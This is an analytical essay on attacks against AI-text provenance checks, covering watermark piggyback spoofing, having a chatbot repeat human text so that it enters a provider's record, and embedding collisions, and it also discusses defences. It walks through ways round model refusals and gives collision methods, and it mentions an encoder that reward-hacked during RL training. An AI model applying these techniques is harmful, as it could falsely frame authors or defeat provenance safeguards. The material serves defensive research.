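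These results are encouraging for someone worried about cheating, but the tests did not include text that mixed model output with human writing. The check relies on the single best-matching entry, and the overlap with that entry doesn't depend on who wrote the remaining words. A text that is half output and half the attacker's own prose should therefore do nearly as well as one made from two outputs, though perhaps a little worse, because only one of its halves can match.

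Lin and colleagues include partial matching in their formal definition. If a student copies part of an essay from the model, the check should recognise the copied part inside the full essay. The guarantee against forgery then covers only a passage of a certain minimum length. An attacker can put one genuine paragraph among nine of his own and get a positive result that is correct only for the genuine paragraph. Sadasivan and colleagues described a similar attack on classifiers in 2023, in which someone adds a short passage to a collaborative document and the detector classifies the whole document as AI-generated. A provider can reduce the confusion by reporting which passage matched.

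### Piggyback spoofing in experiments

The best measurements of what an attacker can achieve by editing come from research on watermarks. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) coined the term "piggyback spoofing" for changing a few words of a watermarked text so that the detector still attributes the result to the model. This takes one query, whereas earlier spoofing attacks needed up to a million queries or millions of watermarked tokens to work out the watermark's pattern.

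Pang and colleagues start from a definition of robustness. A watermark is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every watermarked text x that the detector recognises and every text x′ that is at most ε edits away from x,

Pr[score(x′) < T] < δ

where T is the detection threshold. In words, the detector misses a text with up to ε edits with a probability of less than δ. Designers want ε to be large and δ small, so that nobody can remove the watermark with light editing. The definition puts no condition on what the edits do to the meaning. A proof that a watermark is robust is therefore also a proof that piggyback spoofing succeeds, for any malicious text within ε edits of a real one.

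Their main example uses KGW, a watermark from 2023. Before the model picks each token, KGW uses the secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and makes the green tokens more likely. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. With g green tokens in a text of l tokens, and a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list (here one half), the score is

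z = (g − γl) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

This is how many standard deviations the count is above the count expected without a watermark. The usual threshold is 4, which unmarked text exceeds by chance about three times in 100,000.

The model completed "Alan Turing was born in" with a short biography, and both this text and the spoofed version scored 5.98. In the model's text, Turing is a British scientist who was born in 1912, died in 1954 at the age of 41, and contributed to mathematical biology and chemistry. In the spoofed version, he is an American who was born in 1950, died in 1994 at the age of 43, and contributed to mathematical biology and musicology.

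The experiments used 500 prompts, three watermarks (KGW, Unigram and Exp) and two models that were already modest in 2024, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In the first experiment, Pang and colleagues inserted words from a list of 200 toxic tokens at random positions and recorded how many they could add before the detector stopped recognising the watermark. For every watermark, the median was more than 20 percent of the original length, or at least 40 toxic tokens in a 200-token text. OpenAI's moderation model gave the original texts an average score of about 0.01 for violating OpenAI's usage policy, and the altered texts a median score above 0.8.

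The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would want, since randomly scattered insults don't make a convincing forgery. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make each text inaccurate or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words. With KGW and Llama-2-7B, 94.17 percent of the rewritten texts still scored above the threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In one text about early computers, GPT-4 changed 70 years of computing to 700, 1945 to 1445, and the ENIAC from 1,000 times faster than other calculators to 1,000 times slower. That was one more change than the instructions allowed. The score fell from 4.93 to 4.36, which is still above the threshold.

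Pang and colleagues also worked out how much an attacker can insert. An inserted word is green with probability γ, like any word that someone chose without the key. Adding s such tokens leaves the excess of green tokens unchanged on average but lengthens the text, so the expected score becomes z√(l/(l + s)). It stays at or above T as long as

s/l ≤ (z² − T²)/T²

For the computer text, with a score of 4.93, this allows insertions totaling about 52 percent of the original length. For the Turing text it allows 123 percent, so more than half of the final text could come from the attacker. The result is exact only for Unigram, which uses the same green list for every token. With KGW, an insertion also changes the next token's green list. Unigram is therefore about twice as robust to editing as KGW, which makes it easier to spoof to the same degree.

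Newer watermarks have the same weakness. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, SynthID and SIR, along with KGW and Unigram, on the small models Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B. They either had another model reverse the sentiment of watermarked texts within a limited number of word changes or replaced 5 to 10 percent of the tokens at random. Then they checked whether the detector's score could distinguish the altered texts from unaltered ones. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the score identified no more than 23.1 percent of the altered texts for any watermark. For SynthID, Google's watermark, it identified 3.3 to 13.0 percent. For SIR, which ties its pattern to the meaning of the preceding text to withstand paraphrasing, it identified none of the texts with random replacements. Feng and colleagues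 conclude that the more robust a single pattern is, the less it reveals about tampering, and they propose adding a second, fragile one.

### From watermarks to stored outputs

No one seems to have published a measurement of piggyback spoofing against a lookup of stored outputs. But the central argument still applies, because it requires only a check that tolerates edits regardless of their meaning. The printed part of the Turing biography has 56 words, and the attacker changed five of them. If the original were in a provider's record, the altered version would have a word overlap of 51/56, or 0.91, and a check with a threshold of 0.9 would accept it. GPT-4's three changes to the longer text about computers would lower the overlap even less.

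The amounts differ because a watermark detector has no stored text to compare with. It adds up evidence from each token, so a longer text provides more evidence. Suppose a 200-token output has a z-score of 6. An 800-token output with the same proportion of green tokens has a z-score of 12, because the score grows with the square root of the length. By the formula above, an attacker can add up to 250 tokens to the short output and up to 6,400 to the long one.

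A word-overlap check limits an attacker's additions to a fixed proportion of the stored output. If an attacker adds s new words to a stored output of l words, the submitted text still contains all the stored words, but they make up only l/(l + s) of it. The F1 score is then 2l/(2l + s), which stays at or above 0.9 as long as s is no more than about 22 percent of l. That allows 44 added words for a 200-word output and 177 for an 800-word output. A lookup with a strict threshold therefore lets a piggyback spoofer alter long texts much less than a watermark does, provided the lookup doesn't accept partial matches.

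With embeddings, it is harder to predict which edits will pass, because the effect of a replaced word on the cosine similarity depends on the encoder, and some reversals of meaning barely change it. The public log of Brimhall and colleagues, which uses embeddings, still matched most outputs after they had replaced half the words with synonyms. This is a mild test because synonyms are supposed to preserve meaning, but a spoofer who wants to change a date or insert a "not" needs to alter far fewer words.

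### Topics the model refuses

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, consider piggyback spoofing less important than it may seem. The attacker depends on the model to write most of the text, so he can't produce a text on a harmful topic that the model refuses to discuss. He also needs a new query for each text. They also ask where spoofing begins, since people routinely mix their own words with a model's and designers want watermarks to survive this.

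The point about refusals holds only for texts that are harmful from beginning to end. Changing a tenth of a cake recipe won't turn it into a manual for making explosives, but a few words can make other harmless texts very damaging. A model will write about a politician's career or the usual dose of a painkiller, and the attacker can then add a bribe to the first or an extra zero to the second. In the toxic-token experiment, the models had written harmless texts, and the insertions alone were enough to trigger OpenAI's moderation model. The cost per text also seems a weak objection, since a chatbot query costs next to nothing and an attacker who wants to embarrass a company may need only one good example.

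A forger can avoid both limits by learning the watermark. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on another model's watermarked outputs until it produced the watermark by itself. Such a model can write about anything, but its texts tend to be worse and easier to expose. One method in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *MarkSec* (2026) fooled the detector 98 to 100 percent of the time, but its success rate fell to 47 to 64 percent when the text also had to be good. Gloaguen and colleagues found that learned forgeries leave statistical traces.

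Their test for these traces would probably not help against piggyback spoofing, because a piggybacked text is a mixture of watermarked output and human text. When they inserted human text into watermarked outputs, up to a fifth of the total, the test raised no more false alarms than intended, which is the right behaviour for honest users.

Learning the watermark doesn't help an attacker fool a lookup, because a text with the right statistical pattern must still be close to something in the record. Piggyback spoofing is also little help to someone who wants to frame a student, because the student's essay is very unlikely to differ by only a few dozen words from any answer the model has given, unless someone has had the model write out that essay.

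## Asking the model to repeat or rewrite a text so that it enters the record

An attacker can get a check to accept an existing essay or email by pasting the text into the chatbot and asking for it back with the spelling corrected. The reply is a real output, so the provider adds it to the record. From then on, the original text scores close to 1, even if its author has never used a chatbot.

This method takes one query and requires no knowledge of how the check works. The attacker can choose every word, whereas someone who edits a real output has to leave most of it unchanged. The method therefore suits the accuser and the executive, who need a match for a text that already exists.

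### The experiment with 100 news passages

Sadasivan and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023 on the check that Krishna and colleagues had just proposed, using the code published with it. They took 100 passages, each about 300 tokens long, from a collection of human-written news articles. They used the paraphrasing program DIPPER in place of the provider's model to rewrite each passage. They stored the rewrites in the record as the model's outputs, then submitted the originals, which were not in the record. The check attributed all 100 originals to the model.

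The 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 97 percent, but the difference would hardly matter to an attacker. A bigger limitation is that Sadasivan and colleagues don't report the value of the threshold. With a very low threshold, the check would also have accepted human texts that nobody had paraphrased, so the result doesn't show how selective it was. The record was also tiny, but a larger one would not have protected the originals, because adding entries never shrinks the set of texts the check accepts.

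The same researchers also faked a watermark, which took much more work than fooling the lookup. They queried a small model a million times to learn which words its watermark favoured after each of 181 common words. A person then used the resulting word lists to write a text that begins "the first thing you do will be the best thing you do" and continues in a similar way. It scored 4.36, just above the detector's threshold of 4. Fooling the lookup took one paraphrase per passage, and the passages were ordinary news.

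### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Swapping a stored text with a submitted one changes neither their cosine similarity nor their word overlap. A check that recognises a paraphrase of a stored output will therefore also recognise the original of a stored paraphrase. The detection rates Krishna and colleagues published in support of their check thus also give a rough idea of how often the attack would work. With 15 million stored passages, these rates were between 80 and 97 percent. In the small test on GPT-3.5 answers, the rate was 98.6 percent when DIPPER changed many words but kept the order of the content.

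The estimates are rough because Krishna and colleagues paraphrased model outputs, not human texts. BM25, the formula used to search for the best candidate, also treats the two texts differently, although the final score does not. But an attacker can ask for ten paraphrases and needs only one to be close enough.

If the provider raises the threshold until stored paraphrases no longer match their originals, the check will also miss most paraphrases that users make of real outputs. The attacker can still ask the model for an exact copy, which scores 1 and so passes any threshold. Even a lookup of SHA-256 hashes would accept the target if the model copied it without a mistake. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the check tolerating small differences, though tolerance helps if the model changes a few words or the author later revises the text.

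A low false positive rate doesn't protect against this attack, because it measures how often human texts match unrelated outputs. Here the victim wrote honestly and independently, but the attacker has made the record depend on the victim's text by asking the model to repeat or rewrite it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the usual guarantees against false positives in watermarking assume an attacker who has no access to watermarked text and can't test candidate texts.

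A watermark check would still find no watermark in a human text that a model has repeated, because the writer chose the words without the key and repeating them doesn't change them. A provider that follows the European code will have a watermark on most of its longer texts, so it should be suspicious of a match in the record that has no watermark. However, real outputs also lose much of their watermark when users edit them, and the main reason to add a lookup is to recognise those edited outputs. If the provider required both signals, it would stop this attack, but its record would add little detection.

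### Texts the model would refuse to write

A model may refuse to repeat an openly harmful text, but an attacker can often get around this by having it repeat a harmless version and then making a small edit himself. Suppose he writes a 300-word article in which an inquiry finds that a mayor had not taken money from a developer, and he asks a chatbot to correct the commas. The chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse. Once the corrected article is in the record, he deletes the word "not". The edited article's word overlap with the stored version is still 0.998.

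In piggyback spoofing, the model normally writes most of the attacker's text. Here the attacker writes all of it, and the model only copies a harmless version. The model's refusal to copy harmful text therefore protects only against texts that stay harmful after any small change, such as detailed instructions for making a weapon.

The attacker can also work in steps, asking the model to proofread each version. Every reply is stored as a new output, so the next version only has to be close to that one. In the 100-word example, five such rounds were enough to replace the whole text. He rarely needs this method when the model will copy the target directly, but it lets him bring the stored versions as close to a forbidden text as the model's replies allow, then make the last change himself.

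Linking every variant to the model's original output doesn't prevent this kind of chaining, because the provider's system would treat each proofread version as an original output.

Storing many versions also helps if the target text is still changing. Someone who sees the second draft of a speech can't know the final wording, but he can have the model produce twenty rewrites of the draft, some shorter, some with a new opening. The check will then accept the final speech if it is similar enough to any one of them.

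### Searching prompts as well as outputs

The attack becomes even easier if the provider also searches what users type. Krishna and colleagues suggest doing this to counter a form of evasion in which a user generates a long text in small pieces, adding each new piece to the next prompt, so that no single output resembles the finished text. They write that searching each prompt together with its output removes this concern, because the last prompt contains everything written so far.

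They don't discuss what this would mean for spoofing, but it seems that any text pasted into a prompt would enter the record, even if the model didn't repeat a word of it. Suppose someone pastes in an 800-word essay and asks for comments, and the model replies with 200 words. The stored entry has 1,000 words, 800 of them from the essay, so the essay's word overlap with the entry is 0.89. If the person asks only for a grade, the overlap is almost 1, so a higher threshold wouldn't help here either.

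Many people would also cause such matches by accident. A teacher who asked a chatbot for feedback on a pile of essays would put all of them into the record. If she later ran the essays through the provider's check, it would attribute them all to the model.

The European code would rule out this design for its signatories, since those that keep logs may record only outputs. They could handle text generated in pieces by joining the successive outputs of one conversation and leaving out the user's words. This would miss a user who starts a new conversation for each piece, but that seems a much smaller problem than storing everything users paste in.

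### Proofreading and memorised texts

Even a record of only the model's outputs will contain a lot of human writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About two thirds of the messages related to writing asked ChatGPT to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it, rather than write something new. Some of these messages asked for criticism, which the model can give without repeating the text, but a request to correct grammar usually produces a near copy.

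A novelist who has a chatbot fix her typos does the same thing as an attacker who asks the model to repeat a text, except that the text is her own. If she publishes the corrected chapter, the check will find it in the record with a score of 1. The model did produce this exact text, but she wrote it. A lookup can't show who wrote a text because it only compares the text with the model's recorded outputs.

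Memorised texts such as the Gettysburg Address are the other innocent case. Krishna and colleagues propose searching the training data too, which should work for famous texts. But it won't help someone whose unpublished essay or private email an attacker has pasted in, since neither is likely to be in the training data.

The provider would also have to search only the training data of the model that produced the stored output, because that data was collected before the output existed. People publish model outputs online, and companies collect web pages to train later models. If the provider searched its newest model's data, it would find many outputs of its older models and might dismiss them as memorised human texts.

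### Measuring how much the model changed

A provider might handle proofread texts better if it could tell light editing from real authorship. Thai, Emi and colleagues built EditLens to estimate how much AI edited a text. Most of them work at Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram classifier.

The researchers started with human texts from before 2022, including reviews, news articles and stories. Three AI models from 2025 edited these texts, using prompts from a collection of 303, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". Since the researchers had both versions, they could measure how much each edit had changed the text. One measure was 1 minus the cosine between the two versions' embeddings. Another was the share of phrases in the new version that had a close equivalent in the old one. They then trained a model to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone.

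EditLens correctly sorted 90.2 percent of texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, and 94.0 percent when it only had to separate purely human texts from those with any AI involvement. On a separate collection of texts that AI models had polished to different degrees, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the number of characters changed. Ordinary detectors do worse at this because they tend to classify a polished text as either entirely human or entirely AI-written.

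EditLens can estimate the amount of AI editing fairly well, which could help the victim of a spoof. If she wrote every word herself and an attacker only had a model repeat them, EditLens should find little or no AI editing, which would conflict with the match in the record. This evidence would be useful because it doesn't depend on the record. But a tool that is wrong about 6 percent of the time can't settle a serious dispute, and the models people use in late 2026 are newer than those in the test.

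EditLens scores also don't show who asked for the editing, or why. A low but positive score could equally mean that an author used a chatbot to fix her commas or that an attacker had them fixed and then submitted the corrected version as hers. Thai and colleagues write that they aim to predict the amount of change, not to attribute authorship.

The provider is in a much better position than EditLens because its system has both the prompt and the output while the model is answering. It could compute their similarity before storing anything, and either leave out an output that mostly repeats the user's text or mark it as a copy. It could then discard the prompt, so the record would still contain only outputs. This would probably stop the simplest form of the attack and also prevent the novelist's false match. It would barely reduce detection, because if the model originally wrote the pasted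 text, the record already has an entry for it.

A determined attacker could still get past such a filter by translating the target into Spanish with another company's tool and asking the model to translate it back. The Spanish prompt would share few words with the English output, but the output would still paraphrase the target, perhaps about as closely as one human translation of a paragraph matches another. The provider would need an encoder that works across languages to detect this, and the attacker could respond by submitting a detailed outline of the text instead.

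### Which text came first

Brimhall and colleagues, who designed the public log of fingerprints called a waterlog, address this kind of framing. Suppose a politician gives a speech on Tuesday and an opponent has a model repeat it on Wednesday. The fingerprint enters the log after the speech, and nobody can move it earlier without others noticing. To frame the politician, the opponent would have had to anticipate the speech. They conjecture that this is difficult for high-entropy text, which could plausibly have taken so many forms that nobody could guess it.

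An entry from Wednesday can't be the source of a speech from Tuesday, so this match is no evidence against the politician. That doesn't prove he wrote the speech without AI, since it could have come from another company's model.

The argument works only if other people trust the date of the human text. A televised speech or a newspaper article has such a date. A private email or an unfinished novel may have only the date on a computer file, which its owner can change. The author would then have only that file date to dispute a log whose order anyone can verify, and an investigator could reasonably trust the log more. Authors could protect themselves by publishing a hash of each draft, or just by emailing drafts to someone reliable, but few people will do this before someone accuses them.

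The attacker must also not have seen the text early. The conjecture is about guessing, but co-authors, editors and assistants can read a text before it is public, as the classmate did in the teacher's case. In their criticism of watermarks, Brimhall and colleagues imagine a speechwriter who composes a public figure's speech so that it passes as watermarked. The same speechwriter could ask a model to repeat the finished speech before it is given, and the log would then contain an entry that predates the speech.

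Because the check accepts near matches, the attacker doesn't have to guess the exact words. A company's statement after a data breach is fairly predictable, so a few hundred generated versions might include one that is close enough. For a long and distinctive text, the conjecture seems very plausible.

One step in the waterlog's pseudocode might block exact copies. The provider's system regenerates an output until its entropy reaches a set minimum, and only then logs it. A request for a word-for-word copy fixes nearly every word, so the output's entropy is close to zero and the copy should never reach the log. The same rule would keep out recited speeches like the Gettysburg Address. A paraphrase leaves the model much more choice and would probably pass, and Sadasivan and colleagues succeeded with paraphrases.

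Dates can also seem to clear someone who did use the model. Suppose he generates an article on 1 March, edits it, publishes it on 3 March and has the model repeat the published version on 5 March. The best match is now the 5 March entry, which scores 1 and postdates publication. An investigator has to look at every entry above the threshold to find the one from 1 March. The waterlog returns all such entries, but the check by Krishna and colleagues keeps only the highest score.

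They also recommend that providers return only a yes or no, to protect other users' privacy. Someone who receives a false yes would then have no date to compare with her own. Restricting the search to a certain period avoids part of this problem. If a teacher searches only outputs from before a student handed in an essay, a copy made afterwards can't cause a match, though one made the night before still can.

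### What "unframeable" means for a waterlog

Brimhall and colleagues list unframeability among the properties of their design. In their introduction, they say it should be hard to create text that the model didn't write but that the system recognises as the model's output, though their formal definition is narrower.

In the game that defines unframeability, an attacker adds entries to the log, each with a valid proof. The attacker then picks an entry and tries to convince a verifier that its commitment hides different details, such as another prompt or user. The log is unframeable if the attacker's probability of success is negligible, which follows from the security of the commitment. A provider that logged an output for one user therefore can't later convince a verifier that another user asked for it.

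In the game, it makes no difference whether the model composed the text or copied it from the prompt. The speechwriter can have the speech logged with only truthful details and still satisfy the definition. The broader claim, that framing a text as AI-written is hard, depends on the argument about dates and on the conjecture.

Brimhall and colleagues point out that the commitment could still expose the speechwriter. If the provider opens it, the politician may learn that the request came from his own speechwriter's account and that the prompt contained the whole speech. But the speechwriter could have used a throwaway account, and a provider that follows the European code's rule on recording only outputs would have no prompt to reveal. The provider might also refuse to open the commitment. Brimhall and colleagues find this acceptable because the investigator has already learned that the text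 is probably synthetic, but in the politician's case that conclusion would be false.

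## Different texts that receive similar fingerprints

An attacker can also fool an embedding-based check with a text that says something quite different from a stored output but has a similar embedding. Two different texts with the same or nearly the same code are called a collision.

There must be an enormous number of collisions, in which different texts share a fingerprint. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰⁰ sequences of 300 words, but the 1,024-bit fingerprints in the public log by Brimhall and colleagues can take only about 10³⁰⁸ values. SHA-256 has far fewer possible values than these fingerprints, but it gives similar texts unrelated codes, so an attacker can't work towards a collision step by step. An attacker can do this with an embedding, because each small change to the text shifts the embedding only a little. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to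 Vulnerability* that no code can both keep similar texts close together and resist deliberate collisions.

### Praise turned into criticism

Sometimes the attacker needs to change only a few words. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a watermarked text that praises K.G. as a problem-solver of outstanding character. An attacker turns her into a troublemaker of questionable character and changes her "distinguished" group of Canadians to a "flawed" one. The share of green words, which the watermark favours, falls only from 95 to 85 percent. If the attacker edits only the second half of the text, the share falls to 92 percent.

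The watermark in this example, KGW, survives as expected because it doesn't depend on meaning. Such edits also barely change the embeddings from ordinary encoders, probably because the edited text keeps the same subject and most of the same details, which affect the embedding more than whether the author approves of K.G.

An and colleagues measured the problem with watermarks that choose their green words according to an embedding. They report the AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random text without a watermark. At 100 percent the detector separates the two kinds perfectly, and at 50 percent it does no better than guessing. A low AUC is good for texts that an attacker has maliciously altered, because it means that the watermark has disappeared. With an encoder trained to classify the sentiment of tweets, the AUC for news texts was still 96.7 percent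 after an attacker had reversed their sentiment, so even this encoder did not make the watermark sensitive to sentiment.

### Training the encoder to react to meaning

The remedy of An and colleagues is to train the encoder on examples of both kinds of edit. They took 8,201 news texts and had GPT-4o and a Llama model write 16 paraphrases of each. GPT-4o also produced three malicious versions of each text: one with the sentiment reversed throughout, one with it reversed only in the second half, and one with hate speech inserted. If x is the original, x⁺ a paraphrase, x⁻ a malicious version and f the encoder, training minimises the average of

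max(0, cos(f(x), f(x⁻)) − cos(f(x), f(x⁺)) + α)

This loss is zero when the paraphrase's cosine similarity to the original exceeds the malicious version's by at least α. Suppose α is 0.5, the malicious version has a similarity of 0.95 to the original, and the paraphrase has 0.80. The loss is then 0.65, and contrastive training adjusts the encoder to move the malicious version away from the original and the paraphrase closer to it.

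The encoder then controls a watermark by using the whole text to divide the vocabulary into green and red words. A language model paraphrases the text, favoring green words. The detector recomputes the green list from the submitted text. If the meaning has changed, the new list differs from the old one, and the words in the text match it only by chance. Because the list depends on the whole text, an attacker can't keep the watermark intact by editing only the end. When An and colleagues gave the encoder only the words before each position, edits to the second half were much more likely to leave the watermark intact.

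*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, from the same group, starts with this trained encoder and improves it by trial and error. The encoder earns a reward when the watermark survives a paraphrase and another when it disappears after a malicious edit. On news texts rewritten by Llama-3.1-8B, the methods had the following AUCs, in percent:

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
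|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, no embedding | 100.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive, ordinary encoder | 99.8 | 72.2 | 96.5 | 99.4 |
| Contrastive training | 98.0 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 97.3 | 95.1 | 31.8 | 1.3 |

These are large gains. An AUC below 50 percent means the altered texts tend to score even lower than texts without a watermark. The contrastive method alone still recognised paraphrases poorly, but with reinforcement learning, the AUC for paraphrases rose to between 95 and 100 percent across two datasets and two language models.

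Reversed sentiment remains the harder case, with AUCs of 25 to 37 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 1 to 5 percent for hate speech. Since an AUC is an average over pairs of texts, some reversed texts probably still score high enough to pass. The contrastive method also did less well when a model answered a question and then watermarked its own answer. The detector was close to guessing after sentiment reversal (57.6 percent AUC) and hate speech insertion (50.2 percent), and its AUC for paraphrases was only 70.3 percent.

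Without a correction, the encoder learned to earn rewards during reinforcement learning by giving low scores to any text containing hate speech, whether or not the text had ever carried a watermark. A provider using such an encoder would fail to recognise hateful text that its own model wrote. The researchers countered this by penalising the encoder when altered texts without a watermark scored far from neutral.

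The biggest gap is in the choice of malicious edits used for training. The examples teach the encoder about tone and hate speech, but an attacker who adds a zero to a dose or moves a birth date by forty years changes neither. Adding such edits to the training data would be worth trying, but an encoder that reacts to every number and every "not" may start to reject paraphrases that preserve the meaning again. The researchers also say they didn't test attacks that use translation or summarising.

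No one seems to have tried this kind of encoder in a lookup of stored outputs. In principle it should suit this use quite well, because its training acts directly on the cosine similarity that a lookup uses.

### Unrelated texts built to match

An attacker can also start with a target code and search for unrelated text that produces it. Song, Rush and Shmatikov did this for the language models of the time in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), assuming that the attacker has a full copy of the model, including its parameters.

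An attacker with a full copy of the model can calculate how a slight change at each position of a text would affect the similarity score. A word can't be changed slightly, so Song and colleagues temporarily treat each position as a blend of many words, adjust the blends to raise the score, and then look for real words close to the result. They repeat this until the score stops rising. To keep the new text unrelated to the target, they ban the target's content words and between 500 and 2,000 other words that the model scored as most similar to the target.

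The first targets were two models that decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The collisions were gibberish, but they fooled the models in 97.8 and 97.3 percent of cases. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, the method produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", which the model classified as a paraphrase with at least 99 percent confidence.

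These models read both sentences together, whereas a lookup embeds each text separately. Song and colleagues also tested a chatbot component that is closer to a lookup. It picks the best of 20 candidate replies by comparing separate embeddings of the conversation and each reply. It ranked the collision first 99.8 percent of the time.

Gibberish is easy to filter out because its words are very unpredictable, which a second language model can measure. On the first paraphrase dataset, a filter strict enough to stop 90 percent of the gibberish collisions rejected almost no real sentences. Song and colleagues therefore generated more fluent collisions by also rewarding predictable words. These still fooled the two paraphrase models in 98.6 and 88.8 percent of cases. A filter that stopped 90 percent of them would have rejected 94.9 percent of the real sentences in the first dataset, but only 20.5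 percent in the second.

"Fluent" overstates how well these texts read. One of the natural collisions is "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier but should". A statistical filter may accept this, but no teacher would mistake it for a student's writing.

The collisions also depended heavily on the model they were built for. When the new methods built collisions for one BERT model, between 39 and 65 percent also worked on another BERT model that differed only in its random starting point for fine-tuning. None worked on RoBERTa, a model from a different pretraining run.

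### Photographs with the same hash

An attacker can hide a collision much better in an image than in text, because he can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. The best-known case is NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021 as a way to find known child abuse images on people's devices before they uploaded them to iCloud. A neural network turns each picture into 128 numbers, and 96 fixed dividing planes turn these into a 96-bit code, much as SimHash does for text.

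In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network and the planes from a Mac. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for Apple's database and tried to make 10,000 other photos produce codes from this list. For each photo, they chose the closest dog code and adjusted the pixels to make all 96 bits match, with a penalty for visible changes. This worked for 90.81 percent of the photos and took about 1,190 steps on average. Many of the altered photos had patches of colour, but these were often hard to see.

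Choosing the closest code made the task easier than matching one particular code would have been. But a match with any entry is enough for an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm or have a text attributed to a model.

Apple distributed its database only in encrypted form, but Struppek and colleagues point out that this gives limited protection. An attacker could collect some of the illegal images and compute their codes, and with enough images he would probably obtain some of the codes in the database. Some collisions also occur without an attacker. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) cites a report of naturally occurring ones in ImageNet, a large public collection of photos.

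### Collisions in current text encoders

Text encoders have improved a great deal since 2020, but they can still give nonsense an embedding similar to that of a real text. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) replaced short texts with 64 fragments of one or two characters each. Their program changed one fragment at a time and kept the change if it brought the embedding closer to that of the original text. It had to run the encoder but didn't need access to its internals. After 50,000 trials, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the nonsense and the original was between about 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the encoder and the kind of text. This took roughly 5 to 15 seconds per text on one high-end graphics processor.

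Larger encoders were no safer. The smallest version of Qwen3-Embedding gave an average cosine similarity of 0.914 for short requests to a virtual assistant and 0.720 for scientific claims. A version more than ten times as large gave 0.917 and 0.723.

Whether a cosine of 0.91 would pass a provenance check depends on the encoder. Some encoders give high scores to almost any pair of texts, so their thresholds have to be high too. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing scores between encoders. They also found that a simple gibberish detector caught all of their strings and rejected at most 4.4 percent of normal queries. They don't claim that the method would still work if the text had to look normal.

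Zhang and colleagues attacked semantic caches, which use almost the same rule as a near-match check. A semantic cache stores a chatbot's answers and reuses one when the embedding of a new question is similar enough to that of an old question. The attacker adds a string of words to a malicious request so that its embedding is close to that of an innocent question. Once the attacker submits the request, anyone who later asks the innocent question gets the answer to the malicious request.

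Zhang and colleagues built the string with a public encoder instead of the cache's own, and tried it on the real cache only after it worked with the public one. In tests with 50 ordinary questions, the cache accepted the false match 83.1 percent of the time. The rates were 78.2 percent for Amazon's commercial service and 86.7 percent for Microsoft's.

In a separate test with four small public encoders, collisions built for one encoder also worked on another 50 to 87 percent of the time. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that their nonsense text transferred poorly between encoders, as Song and colleagues had found with BERT and RoBERTa. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the methods. Zhang and colleagues saw the most transfer between encoders with similar designs and training, and more collisions would also pass at a lower threshold.

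### What an attacker would need against a lookup

An attacker can easily find a target in a provider's record of past outputs, because any answer he gets from the model will do. With NeuralHash, by contrast, he had to guess which images were in a secret database.

Access to the encoder is more of an obstacle. P-SP, the encoder Krishna and colleagues tested, is public. A public log like the one Brimhall and colleagues propose could hardly keep its encoder secret, because outsiders would need it to compute fingerprints. A provider with a private record can train its own encoder and never release it, which should stop many collisions. However, the results from commercial caches suggest it would be unwise to rely on this.

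Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of secrecy, in which the system adds the same secret five-token string to every text before embedding it. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most 21 percentage points, from above 80 percent. Keeping SimHash's random directions secret would probably help even less, because the fingerprints of two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ in only about 46 of 1,024 bits on average, whatever the directions are.

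The colliding text also has to be useful to the attacker. Forty strange words at the end of a student's essay would expose a false accuser, so he would do better to have the model repeat the essay. Someone who wants to embarrass the provider can usually just edit a real output. Collisions are most useful for an entirely harmful text, which the model would refuse to write or copy. The attacker could keep the harmful part readable and add a string that moves the text's embedding closer to that of a stored output, as Zhang and colleagues did with malicious requests. Those requests were short, however, and a longer harmful part would be harder for the added string to outweigh. No one seems to have published such an attack on a provenance check.

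### Requiring shared words as well

A provider can make collisions much harder to produce by requiring a submitted text to share enough words with the stored output, as well as have a similar embedding. The gibberish about mortgages shares hardly any words with the question about cannabis oil, so it would fail the word test. Gupta and colleagues kept all of the original's words of three or more letters out of their fragments, so those would fail too.

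The closest experiment is in *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton planted pairs of malicious documents among 67,941 posts from a computer security forum and tried to make a search system return both for a certain question. When the search used only embeddings, 19 of 50 attacks put both documents in the top five results. When it used a weighted average of the embedding score and a BM25 score, none did at any of three weightings. Zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 6 percent.

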